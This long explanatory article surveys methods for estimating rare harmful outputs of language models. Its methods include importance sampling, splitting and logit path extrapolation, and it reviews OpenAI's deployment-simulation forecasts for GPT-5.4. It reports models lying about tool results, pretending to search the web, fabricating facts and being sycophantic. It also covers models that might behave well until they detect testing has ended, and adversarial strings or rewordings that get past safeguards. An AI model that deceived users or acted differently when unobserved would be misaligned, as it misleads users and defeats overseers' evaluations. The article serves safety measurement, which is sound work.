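About 99% of samples of 1,000 replies contain no harmful story. These samples give estimates near 0.00005, half the true rate, which look precise because every weight in the sample is the same. The other 1% contain a story, which adds 5/1,000 = 0.005 and makes the estimate about 50 times too high. The estimates average to the true rate, but very few are close to it. Their variance is 2.5 times that of plain sampling, so the analyst would have done better with plain sampling. If the proposal could never produce such a story, the estimate would settle at half the true rate however many replies the analyst drew.

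Drawing some of the replies from the target limits how large the weights can get, as in the defensive sampling that Liu described for videos. If half the replies come from the target, no reply can have a weight above 2, and a story has a weight of 1.7. The variance is then only 17% lower than with plain sampling, so nearly all of the benefit of importance sampling is lost.

The largest possible weight also determines how tightly a clean sample bounds the target's rate. If no event can weigh more than W, then k replies from the proposal without an event put that rate below about 3W/k, with 95% confidence. When half the replies come from the target, W is 2 and the bound is 6/k, twice the bound from an ordinary clean log. The bound would be much lower if the analyst knew that every event had a tiny weight, but that would require knowing that the proposal hadn't missed any kind of event.

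### Rare inputs to small models

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), Wu and Hilton of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) applied importance sampling to inputs instead of replies. They used very small language models, with one, two or four layers. The models always chose the most likely next token, so the only randomness was in the input, a random string of tokens such as English words, Spanish words or fragments of computer code. The event was the model choosing one particular next token that it hardly ever chose.

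To find the true probabilities, they ran each model on eight kinds of random input, with 4.3 billion inputs of each kind. They tested their methods on tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each method could use only about 65,000 inputs, so plain sampling would produce any one of these tokens less than once on average.

They tried two ways of choosing inputs that were more likely to produce the rare token. The simpler method treated each position in the string separately, making a token more common there if it tended to raise the rare token's score. The other changed one token at a time, in a random walk towards inputs that gave the rare token a high score, so it could find tokens that had an effect only in combination.

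They compared these with activation extrapolation, which does not require finding any input that causes the event. They recorded the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, for random inputs, fitted a distribution to them, and calculated how often that distribution would produce the event. One version fitted a normal curve to the gap between the rare token's score and the highest score. A more elaborate version split each set of activations into two uncorrelated parts and paired every first part with every second part, which turned 65,000 samples into about 4 billion artificial ones. This pairing gives the right answer only if the two parts are independent, which is a stronger condition than being uncorrelated.

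The table shows the factor by which each method was typically wrong, converted from the average squared errors that Wu and Hilton measured on a logarithmic scale.

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same guess for every token | 13 | 14 | 14 |
| Normal curve | 11 | 12 | 12 |
| Recombined activations | 7.1 | 9.2 | 9.3 |
| Importance sampling, positions separate | 4.4 | 6.0 | 7.5 |
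| Importance sampling, random walk | 6.1 | 5.9 | 5.3 |

Importance sampling did best for every size of model, but even its best estimates for the four-layer model were typically wrong by a factor of five. Many of the raw estimates were zero, so the researchers adjusted each method's output with a formula fitted to the true probabilities of other tokens. An analyst would not have those probabilities, so the errors would be larger in real use. Recombining activations worked better with more samples but remained less accurate than importance sampling, which suggests that the independence assumption is the main problem.

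Importance sampling fails if nobody can find an input that causes the event. ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* gives the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a function that scrambles any input into one of 2²⁵⁶ outputs. Finding an input that leads to a chosen output is infeasible, so importance sampling would estimate a probability of zero, even though we can work out that it is about 1 in 2²⁵⁶. ARC is interested in this case because a model might behave well until it sees a clue that testing is over, and that clue could be just as hard to find.

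The experiments were far from realistic. The unwanted output was a single token, which developers could block with a filter, and the input tokens were independent of one another, so the inputs were mostly nonsense.

### Reaching a rare event in likelier steps

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, tried a different method on the same test in July. Adaptive multilevel splitting breaks one rare event into a series of likelier steps. It requires a score that rises as a case gets closer to being an event. Here the score is the rare token's lead over its strongest rival, which is negative when the token is behind, and the event is a score of at least zero. For rising levels L₁, L₂ and so on, up to zero,

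P(event) = P(score ≥ L₁) × P(score ≥ L₂, given score ≥ L₁) × …

An analyst could estimate each factor as follows:

1. Draw 1,000 cases and score them.
2. Set the level so that a tenth of the cases reach it, and discard the rest.
3. Copy the survivors until there are 1,000 again, then alter each copy at random, undoing any change that takes it below the level.
4. Repeat until the level reaches the event, then multiply the shares that survived.

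If a tenth of the cases survive each round, six rounds reach an event with a probability of one in a million. If the altered copies were as good as fresh independent cases, the estimate would typically be within about 23% of the truth. Plain sampling would need 18.5 million cases to be as accurate.

Parulekar and Liu alter the activations instead of the text, because activations, unlike words, can be changed by small amounts. They fit a heavy-tailed distribution to the activations from ordinary inputs and use it to keep the altered activations plausible. The method's accuracy therefore depends on how good that fitted distribution is, and they attribute some of their worst underestimates to it. The most extreme activations may also not correspond to any text that someone could send.

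Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, work with text directly, using tools from statistical physics. They studied a model with 8 million parameters that writes children's stories, and asked how often it writes something very hard to read, according to a standard formula for reading age. They sampled from a tilted distribution, in which

tilted probability is proportional to p(x) × e^(tilt × score)

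To do this, they cut a story at a random point, had the model write a new ending, and accepted or rejected the result by a rule that favours higher scores. They repeated this many thousands of times at each of several tilts, then reweighted the stories to recover the original distribution.

Using about 400 million tokens, the same number as for plain sampling, the researchers could estimate probabilities orders of magnitude smaller. The estimates far out in the tail were still rough. Some changed by nearly 100% when the researchers doubled the number of steps, so they trust only the order of magnitude. Many of the hardest-to-read stories sampled this way repeated one syllable dozens of times, and the model gave some of this gibberish a high probability.

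Both methods need a graded score. Reading age rises smoothly, but a yes-or-no grade doesn't show when a harmless reply is getting closer to a harmful one. Dorman and colleagues suggest using a smoother measure that correlates with the behaviour. For dangerous advice, researchers would first have to find such a measure and check that it still tracks the danger in the tail.

### Scoring an estimate of one in a billion

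Comparing these methods also requires a measure of error. Ordinary squared error is unsuitable because, when rates are very small, it stays small even if the estimate is far off in relative terms. If the true rate is one in a billion and the estimate is one in a million, the estimate is 1,000 times too high, but the squared error is only about 10⁻¹².

Wu and Hilton mainly used the Itakura–Saito loss. For a true rate θ and an estimate g, it is

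θ/g − ln(θ/g) − 1

This depends only on the ratio of the two rates. It is also a proper scoring rule, meaning that forecasters minimize their expected loss by reporting their honest estimate. But it is infinite when the estimate is zero, so Wu and Hilton had to adjust their methods' outputs before scoring them.

Parulekar and Liu propose a proper scoring rule that stays finite:

loss = ∫ (t − θ) × (t + ε)^(−α) dt, from t = θ to t = g

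The small constant ε keeps the loss finite at zero, and α sets how much more heavily the loss penalises underestimates than overestimates. The loss is then multiplied by θ^(α − 2), so that an error of a given factor adds about the same amount to it at every rate. When ε is zero, setting α to 2 gives the Itakura–Saito loss, and setting α to 0 gives half the squared error before that scaling.

| Scoring rule | Ten times too low | Ten times too high | Estimate of zero |
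|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error of the logarithms | 5.3 | 5.3 | Infinite |
| Itakura–Saito | 6.7 | 1.4 | Infinite |
| New rule, α = 2 | 6.7 | 1.4 | Finite |
| New rule, α = 1.5 | 3.0 | 3.0 | Finite |

The ranking of the methods depended on α. With an α of 1.5, splitting did best on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with recombined activations on the two-layer model. With an α of 2, recombined activations beat splitting, because they tend to overestimate and the rule penalises overestimates lightly. A developer deciding whether to release a model may well prefer a method that overestimates. They could instead add a safety margin to the estimates from splitting, but the margin would have to be large because those estimates vary more from token to token.

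The "true" rates are uncertain too. A token with a probability of one in a billion comes up only about four times in 4.3 billion inputs, so its measured rate has a standard error of 48%. That is still small compared with the errors of the methods.

### Harmful replies to a single request

Angell and colleagues applied importance sampling to whole replies from larger models. They held the request fixed and estimated its elicitation probability. Their brute-force test covered five models and 313 harmful requests. The earlier figures for Llama-3.1-8B and Olmo-3-7B come from that test.

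| Model | Requests answered harmfully in one greedy reply | Requests with a harmful reply among 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The number of replies per request can change which model looks safer. With few replies, Llama-3.1-8B answered fewer requests harmfully than Qwen2.5-7B, but with about 1,000, it answered more of them harmfully.

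For each target, the researchers used a less safe variant of the same model as the proposal. They chose its settings to give low-variance estimates on a tenth of the requests, then used those settings for all of them. With 1,000 replies per request, the estimates mostly agreed with the brute-force ones. Importance sampling matched brute force with 10 to 20 times fewer replies. It could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 replies, whereas 500 replies sampled directly from the target would contain no event that rare 95% of the time.

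The saving is much smaller than the 1,100-fold saving in the toy example, probably because real weights vary widely from reply to reply. At 1,000 replies per request, it still cuts the number of replies needed to test one model from 3.13 million to 313,000.

The brute-force results can't confirm the smallest estimates. The comparison left out requests for which brute force found no harmful reply, and where it found one in 10,000, the true probability could be anywhere from 0.03 to 5.6 in 10,000. Some of the importance-sampling estimates were far lower, including one of 5 in a trillion. If the true probability were that low, brute force would almost certainly find no harmful reply in 10,000, but it would probably find none at 1 in 100,000 either. A proposal that missed the target's most likely harmful replies would also produce a tiny estimate, as in the example with the stories.

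The researchers also tested questions that were not requests for harm, with 20 leading questions for sycophancy (agreeing with users to please them) and 20 for hallucination (making things up). For both models, importance sampling was at least as accurate as plain sampling at every sample size. Its advantage was largest for sycophancy, the rarer behaviour.

### The same request in other words

An elicitation probability applies to one exact wording of a request. Angell and colleagues had another model, Grok-3, write 25 ordinary paraphrases of each of 309 requests. Grok-3 refused to reword four other requests, all about biosecurity. They then estimated the probability of a harmful reply to each version.

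Paraphrasing often changed the probability by several orders of magnitude. For one request about spreading xenophobia, Llama-3.1-8B's estimated probability rose from about one in 8 million with the original wording to 28% with the worst of the 25 paraphrases.

Picking the highest of 25 uncertain estimates exaggerates such differences, because it favours estimates that are too high by chance. To check for this, the researchers drew 100 plain replies to the original and worst wordings of 100 requests. With the worst wordings, the share of requests with at least one harmful reply rose from 11% to 61% for Llama-3.1-8B, from 17% to 64% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 5% to 31% for Phi-4. The sensitivity to wording is therefore real, and a safe result for one wording is little evidence about the same request in other words.

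To forecast the worst wording in a larger set, they measured F(τ), the share of tested wordings with an elicitation probability no higher than τ. The chance that at least one of n new wordings exceeds τ is then

1 − F(τ)^n

The researchers tested this by using 30% of the 7,725 paraphrases to forecast the other 70%, and the forecasts were close.

This was an easier test than forecasting for new requests. They split the paraphrases at random, and with 25 for each request, almost every request must have had paraphrases in both groups, so the "unseen" queries were new wordings of requests already in the test. The formula also forecasts no risk above the highest probability in the tested set, because F is 1 there. Jones and colleagues fit a tail to go beyond that point, and importance sampling could give them better elicitation probabilities to fit it to.

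Neither step gives a rate for ordinary traffic, because all the requests were chosen to be harmful. Angell and colleagues suggest modelling ordinary users' prompts as future work.

### Following a trend to the original model

In 2026, Pernice and Aranguri proposed Logit Path Extrapolation, which also uses a less safe variant but corrects for it with a fitted line instead of weights. They blend the two models' scores for each next token, with α as the original model's share, so α = 0 is the less safe variant and α = 1 is the original. They measure how often the blend complies with a harmful request at several values of α where compliance is common, then extend the line to α = 1 to estimate the original model's rate.

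The method depends on the empirical pattern that, once the compliance rate is below about 50%, its logarithm falls in roughly a straight line as α rises. Suppose a blend complies 30% of the time when α is 0.5 and 3% of the time when α is 0.6. The rate falls tenfold for every 0.1, so the forecast for the original model, where α is 1, is 3 in a million. If the true slope over the remaining distance were 10% shallower, the rate would be about two and a half times the forecast.

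Pernice and Aranguri tested the method on Qwen 3 4B with harmful requests from HarmBench, a public dataset. They kept only the requests that the model never complied with in 100 rollouts (complete sampled replies), then split these into requests it complied with at least once in 100,000 rollouts and requests it never complied with. They used AUROC to measure how well their method and plain sampling ranked the first group above the second. Their method matched plain sampling while using up to 30 times fewer rollouts, or 20 times fewer with 100 rollouts at every value of α.

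They describe this as estimating how often the model misbehaves, but AUROC measures only the ranking. If every forecast were 100 times too high, the AUROC would be the same. The result supports using the method to pick out requests that deserve a longer test, but it is much weaker evidence that a forecast of 3 in a million is accurate.

The fitting procedure probably biases forecasts upwards. It moves through blends towards the original model and stops at the first one with no compliant rollouts, so it keeps a blend with a very low rate only if at least one of its rollouts happened to comply. If the true rate is 0.5%, a sample of 100 rollouts has no compliant ones 61% of the time, and the samples that do have some show an average rate of 1.3%.

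Pernice and Aranguri also found that their method beat importance sampling, but they used the less safe variant directly as the proposal. Angell and colleagues had tuned their proposal to reduce the variance, so it is still unclear how the two methods would compare at their best.

Importance sampling requires the proposal to produce every kind of harmful reply that the target produces, often enough to appear in the sample. If it does, more replies bring the estimate closer to the truth, whatever the shape of the trend between the two models. Logit Path Extrapolation has no weights that can become very large, but more rollouts won't correct its forecast if the trend stops being linear where nobody has measured it. The resulting error can be in either direction, whereas importance sampling usually gives estimates that are too low when it fails.

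### Finding an example and estimating a rate

Red teams, the people or programs that try to make a model fail, need only one example of failure. Suppose a search program finds that a string of 20 random-looking tokens defeats a model's safeguards. If there are 50,000 possible tokens, the chance of producing that string at random is about 1 in 10⁹⁴. No user will ever send it by accident, so it has no noticeable effect on the failure rate in ordinary use. But an attacker who runs the same program can send it every day.

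A search that finds nothing doesn't give an upper bound on the rate either, because the rule of three doesn't apply to inputs the search program selected.

Wu and Hilton point out that any method of searching for failures can be used for importance sampling if the analyst can calculate how likely each input is, both in the search and in ordinary use. A failure that the search finds often but users would almost never trigger then gets a tiny weight in the estimated failure rate. Most search programs can't supply these probabilities because they keep inputs that work and build on them.

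### What the weights require

An analyst needs the probability that each model assigns to every token of every reply. Developers can calculate these probabilities for their own models, but outside researchers often can't for commercial ones. Angell and colleagues also need the target's internal parameters to create their proposal. Dorman and colleagues' physics-based method needs only the text of the replies, because the model itself writes the new endings and its probabilities cancel out of the calculation.

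The weights vary much more for long outputs, because each weight is a product over all the tokens. Suppose the logarithm of the ratio between the two models' probabilities varies by 0.1 from token to token, independently. The weights then typically vary by a factor of about 4 across 200-token replies, and by a factor of about 22,000 across 10,000-token agent runs. A few of those agent runs would dominate any estimate.

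Angell and colleagues give formulas for models that reason before answering and for conversations with several turns, but did not test them. Even if the judge reads only the final answer, the weight has to include the reasoning, which may be much longer than the answer. In a conversation, a simulated user has to write the user's turns, so the estimate also depends on how realistic that user is.

Grading errors are a problem even for short replies. In the first toy example, each true event has a weight of 0.001. A harmless reply has a probability of 0.9999 under the target and 0.9 under the proposal, so its weight is about 1.1. If the grader wrongly flags one harmless reply, it counts as much as 1,100 true events. In a sample of 1,000, that error raises the estimate from 1 in 10,000 to 12 in 10,000.

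If the grader wrongly flags one harmless reply in 10,000, about 9% of such samples will contain a false flag. On average the estimate is twice the true rate, the same error plain sampling would give with this grader. Importance sampling concentrates that error in a few samples, whose estimates are far too high, and leaves the rest nearly correct.

That concentration makes the mistakes easier to find if a second reader starts with the largest weights, as with a stratified log. Checking the flagged replies won't find harmful ones that the grader missed, and missing just one with a large weight can remove most of the estimate.

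Logit Path Extrapolation is less sensitive to false flags because it uses blends that comply often. One false flag in 10,000 hardly changes a compliance rate of 3%. But if the grader detects the less safe variant's blunt answers more reliably than the original model's subtler ones, the measured rate will fall too steeply along the path, and the forecast will be too low.

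## Checking forecast rates against real deployments

The fourth premise of the rule of three is that future use resembles the sample. An analyst can't confirm this from the sample, because the future conversations haven't happened yet, but a developer can test it by recording a forecast, releasing the model and counting how often the behaviour occurs. Williams and colleagues did this for GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released in March 2026, and made similar comparisons retrospectively for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2.

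### Replaying old conversations with a new model

Their method, deployment simulation, has five steps:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent traffic. Keep each conversation up to that message and discard the rest.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search these replies for new kinds of misbehaviour, and add any that matter to the list.
4. Fix a grader prompt for each behaviour and grade the replies. The share flagged is the forecast.
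5. After release, run the same graders on real conversations with the new model.

Each item is one reply. The earlier turns stay as they were, including those that the old model wrote.

The researchers used about 1.3 million conversations: 700,000 with GPT-5.4, from 12 to 26 March 2026, and 200,000 with each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. They tracked 20 behaviours. Eleven were kinds of disallowed content, such as hate or help with violence, and most of the other nine were forms of dishonesty, such as inventing a tool's results. GPT-5 Thinking graded the conversations, and for those nine behaviours it also read the model's written-out reasoning.

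Starting from real conversations also makes the test harder for the model to recognise, which matters because a model might behave better when it knows it is being tested. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real use, it labelled 5.1% of the simulated conversations and 5.4% of the real ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9% for conventional test suites.

### Forecasts and outcomes for GPT-5.4

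The table shows some of the best and worst forecasts, as rates per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | Forecast | Measured after release | GPT-5.2's measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 198.2 | 206.8 | 65.0 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 15.9 | 15.9 | 25.0 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 22.6 | 17.6 | 45.0 |
| Harassment | 36.5 | 63.4 | 56.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 127.2 | 322.3 | 267.7 |
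| Calculator hacking | 1.7 | 35.2 | 11.0 |

Lying about tools became three times as common, and the forecast was within 5% of the measured rate. The largest error was for calculator hacking (the pretended web searches that first appeared with GPT-5.1), which was 21 times as common as forecast. A developer who compared the forecast with GPT-5.2's rate would have expected a large improvement, but calculator hacking became three times as common.

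Across all 60 forecasts (20 behaviours for each of three models), the correlation between forecast and measured rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary of the study, reports a median error of 1.5-fold, with the worst errors roughly ten times larger.

A high correlation is easy to get here because some behaviours are over 100 times as common as others, and common ones tend to stay common from one model to the next. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation of 0.88 between forecast and outcome. Using GPT-5.2's rates as the forecast, with no simulation, gives 0.87. The median errors are also close, at 1.47-fold and 1.53-fold.

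The simulation did better at predicting whether a rate would rise or fall. Among rates that changed by at least 1.5-fold, it got the direction right 84% of the time. OpenAI's existing tests use "challenging prompts", real prompts on which earlier models had failed, and cover nine kinds of disallowed content. In the 13 large changes for which both methods made a prediction, the simulation was right 12 times and the challenging prompts seven. Three of the challenging prompts' six errors were on extremism, where they predicted no change because no model had failed any of them. Without those three, the simulation was right on nine of the remaining ten changes and the challenging prompts on seven.

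Whether a rate will rise or fall is easier to forecast than the rate itself. The researchers compared simulated rates for the old and new models, so any distortion that affects both equally cancels out. The test is also lenient, because a forecast only has to get the direction right. For extremism, the simulated rate rose from 0.8 to 1.3 per 100,000, which is consistent with one event for GPT-5.2 and two for GPT-5.4 in samples of 200,000. This forecast counted as a success because the real rate also rose, from 0.8 to 4.6 per 100,000.

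### Two ways to score a forecast

Williams and colleagues mostly describe errors by dividing the larger of the forecast and measured rates by the smaller, using Jeffreys estimates to avoid dividing by zero. A forecast that is ten times too high has the same multiplicative error as one that is ten times too low, whether the behaviour is rare or common.

For their formal tests they used the binomial log-likelihood, which measures how improbable the observed count would be if the forecast were correct. For a forecast p, and K events among N replies, the loss per reply is

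loss = −[K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p)] / N

A perfect forecast still has some loss. If the measured rate is θ and both rates are small, a forecast of p adds approximately

θ ln(θ/p) − θ + p

The two measures disagree about which of GPT-5.4's forecasts was worst.

| Behaviour | Multiplicative error | Added loss per 100,000 replies |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 2.5 | 105 |
| Calculator hacking | 21 | 73 |

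The forecast was too low by 195 events per 100,000 replies for fabricated facts, but by only 34 for calculator hacking. Log-likelihood adds up the log probability that the forecast gave to the outcome of each reply, so an error about a common behaviour can outweigh a much larger relative error about a rare one.

Log-likelihood also penalises overestimates more heavily than underestimates. If the measured rate is 10 per 100,000, a forecast of 1 adds 14 to the loss and a forecast of 100 adds 67. A developer who is mainly worried about missing a danger would want underestimates penalised more. The researchers say that they care more about multiplicative errors, but chose log-likelihood for the tests because it matches the way the sample was drawn. Log-likelihood also gives little weight to ratios between tiny counts, which are often due to chance.

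### The comparison with doing nothing

The data did not support the main preregistered hypothesis, that the simulation would have a lower average loss than assuming GPT-5.2's rates would continue. The researchers calculated the difference in loss for each of the 20 behaviours, then tried every way of reversing the signs of these differences, about a million combinations. In 66% of them, the average favoured the simulation at least as much as in the real data (p = 0.66).

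Three behaviours dominated that average. Per 100,000 replies, the simulation did worse than the old rates by 100 units on fabricated facts and 57 on calculator hacking, but better by 97 on lying about tools. The differences on the other 17 behaviours almost cancelled out. This study found no advantage for the simulation, but the result depends too heavily on three behaviours to show that the two methods are equally good.

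The simulation's forecasts were closer to the deployment rates than the old rates were for 11 of the 20 behaviours. These included eight of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by at least 1.5-fold and three of the nine whose rates changed less. OpenAI emphasises the first group because large changes matter most to a release decision. But the old rates are bound to do badly in that group, since it includes only behaviours for which they are wrong by at least 1.5-fold. A developer also doesn't know before release which behaviours will be in it.

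The forecasts and the analysis also changed along the way, as the p-values show.

| Stage | Simulation against GPT-5.2's rates | Simulation against challenging prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts registered on 6 March | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| Revised forecasts registered on 20 April | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| After corrections to the analysis | 0.66 | 0.047 |

The April forecasts came from a more realistic version of the simulation. The researchers registered them a day before they first looked at the outcomes, so the forecasts were blind. They were not made entirely in advance, though, because GPT-5.4 had already been released.

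The researchers then found two mistakes. They had entered GPT-5.2's rate for fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which made the old rates look like a much worse forecast than they were. Correcting this raised the p-value from 0.20 to 0.66. The other mistake had weakened the challenging-prompts forecasts. The researchers advise against treating the final p-value of 0.047 as confirmation because they made these corrections after seeing the outcomes. Both corrections weakened the case for their own method, which is a reason to trust their account.

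Even after correction, the forecasts from challenging prompts were easy to outperform. To convert test scores into rates, the researchers fitted a line for each behaviour to data from only three earlier models. GPT-5.4 failed none of the prompts about non-violent wrongdoing, so the line predicted a rate of 0.7 per 100,000, but the measured rate was 11.4 per 100,000.

A more realistic simulation did not improve every forecast. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the model, estimated that 99.9534% of replies would comply with the harassment policy, which implies 46.6 violations per 100,000 replies. The April forecast was 36.5, further from the measured rate of 63.4. OpenAI also took the card's early estimates as a sign that very significant increases in misbehaviour were unlikely. Five of the 20 measured rates were more than double GPT-5.2's, although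 none of those five exceeded 210 per 100,000.

### Changed inputs and an unfaithful environment

A forecast can fail because users send different inputs from those it was based on, or because the simulation doesn't reproduce the conditions in which the model runs. Williams and colleagues separated these causes after GPT-5.4's release by rerunning the model on conversations from its own deployment. The model and inputs now matched the deployment, so any remaining gap between the simulated and measured rates came from the environment. They measured the effect of the inputs by comparing this simulation with the original one, which had used GPT-5.2's conversations.

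The simulated environment caused most of the largest errors. If it had been perfect, the worst error would have been about 2.5-fold instead of 21-fold. For calculator hacking, this implies that even with the right inputs, the simulation produced the behaviour at most about an eighth as often as real use did. The researchers suspect the cause was that their sampling software differed from ChatGPT's. They have since addressed the difference but give no new ChatGPT forecasts to show how much this helped.

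For a model that uses tools, the fourth premise therefore requires the tools, the standing instructions and the surrounding software to match, as well as what users type. A clean log from a test environment with a broken browser tool would provide little evidence about calculator hacking, even if its prompts were representative.

A developer can measure some of this error before release by replaying the old model's conversations with the old model. In that simulation, GPT-5.2's harassment rate was 37.6 per 100,000, compared with 56.0 in real use. Scaling GPT-5.4's forecast by the same ratio raises it from 36.5 to 54.4, much closer to the measured 63.4. But for non-violent wrongdoing, the same correction lowers the forecast from 12.0 to 8.0, further from the measured 11.4, so the distortion from simulation evidently differs between models.

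### Drift within one deployment

The simulation used GPT-5.2 conversations from 11 December to 31 January, so the newest were almost six weeks old when measurement of GPT-5.4 began. The researchers had chosen a long period to cover more kinds of use and smooth out seasonal changes. They later concluded that the most recent traffic might have been better, because rates changed so much while a single model was deployed.

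That drift was often larger than the change from one model to the next. This was not true for the quarter of behaviours that varied most, so a new model release can still cause a big jump.

Some of the apparent drift must be chance. A sample of 200,000 conversations over about seven weeks has fewer than 30,000 a week. A behaviour with a steady rate of 10 per 100,000 would occur about three times a week, and weekly counts of one or five would not be unusual. Using only the latest week would make the estimates noisier, so a developer has to balance more recent inputs against larger counts.

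### Agents whose tools change the world

An agent's work is much harder to replay than a chat, because an agent may edit files and contact other computers hundreds of times in one run. Giving an unreleased model access to the real systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model simulate the tools' responses, and tried this on about 120,000 runs by coding agents that OpenAI's staff had used.

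To check how realistic the simulated runs were, the researchers showed a GPT-5.4-based judge a real run and a simulated one and asked which was real. With a basic simulator, the judge picked the simulated run 11.6% of the time. The researchers then gave the simulator the original run, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, past tool responses and read-only access to network services. This raised the figure to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

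When they replayed GPT-5.4's runs with GPT-5.4 itself, the rates of misbehaviour also roughly matched those in real use. This is better evidence than the judge's difficulty telling simulated runs from real ones, since a simulation could look convincing and still lack the rare tool failure that triggers a behaviour. They also forecast rates for GPT-5.5 but report no later counts to check those forecasts against.

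### Forecasts from public conversations

Outside evaluators rarely have a developer's logs. Williams and colleagues tested a substitute by replaying 100,000 WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts based on these conversations were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent ChatGPT traffic. The WildChat forecasts were right about which of two models had the lower rate of a behaviour 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

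Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended the test to five OpenAI models. The forecasts had a correlation of 0.65 with the measured rates, and 95% of them were within a factor of 11. They call the forecasts surprisingly accurate, which is fair given how old the conversations were. However, a factor of 11 in either direction is too wide for most release decisions.

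The errors were about 37 times larger for the six behaviours most closely connected with agents and tools, such as lying about tools and calculator hacking. WildChat contains little that would trigger these behaviours. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages, and 3% consisted only of a greeting. Outside evaluators usually can't see a model's reasoning, but hiding it from the grader increased the average error for the dishonesty-related behaviours only from 3.6-fold to 4.0-fold.

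Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to rank 15 models from four companies. They could not check those models' rates against real use, because the other companies' logs are private too.

### The same grader before and after release

OpenAI ran this study on its own models and private data, so nobody outside can repeat it in full. It also used its own grader for both the forecasts and the measurements they were checked against, so a mistake that the grader makes equally often before and after release makes the forecast look more accurate than it is. Suppose a behaviour's true rate rises from 1 to 3 per 100,000 after release, and the grader also wrongly flags 30 harmless replies per 100,000 both times. The forecast would be 31 and the measured rate 33. The forecast would seem accurate to within 7%, although the behaviour had become three times as common.

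Agreement between forecast and outcome therefore supports the fourth premise but not the second, that the grader recognises events. Williams and colleagues used graders that OpenAI had validated earlier, but they acknowledge that some of these depend on the model's reasoning being honest and legible. For example, a reply counts as a fabricated fact only if the reasoning indicates that the model knew the claim was untrue. If a later model reasoned less openly, the measured rate could fall even if what users read stayed the same.

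Grading only the final reply leaves out failures that build up over several turns. The new model answers once, in a conversation that the old model shaped, and the user never reacts to its answer. The researchers found no meaningful improvement when they simulated several turns, but they describe those experiments as preliminary.

OpenAI states that the method can't be expected to measure behaviours rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. The extremism forecast was close to this limit. Two events in 200,000 have an exact 95% interval from 0.1 to 3.6 per 100,000, so sampling chance could explain much of the gap between the forecast of 1.3 and the measured 4.6. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations is 50 times rarer than the limit. For such failures, Williams and colleagues suggest sampling dangerous conversations more heavily and correcting for this afterwards. That would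 not help if the failure depends on a new tool that no old conversation contains.

### A similar check at a bank

In *Screen Before You Serve*, Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues (2026) made a comparable check on a customer-service agent at the digital bank Nubank, simulating the customers as well as the tools. For each of four versions of the agent, they compared 250 simulated conversations with 1,000 real ones, using a language-model judge to look for failures such as not checking a customer's details.

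The simulated and real failure scores correlated at 0.74. The simulation ranked the best and worst versions correctly but swapped the middle two. With only four versions, this is weak evidence, since a random ranking would put at least five of the six pairs in the right order, as the simulation did, 17% of the time. The worst version scored 0.556 in simulation and 0.437 in real use.

The simulated customers also wrote much more than real ones. The customer wrote no more than 50 words in 89% of real conversations, compared with 22% of simulated ones. OpenAI's method avoids this problem by keeping what real users wrote. The Nubank failures were thousands of times more common than most of those OpenAI tracked, so 250 conversations were enough to compare versions. A sample of that size would almost never contain an event with a rate of 3 in 100,000. Some of the study's authors work for Guardrails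 AI, the company that makes the simulator.

OpenAI again estimated rates of disallowed content from representative traffic before releasing GPT-5.5, and its safety document for GPT-5.6 has a section on forecasting changes with deployment simulation.
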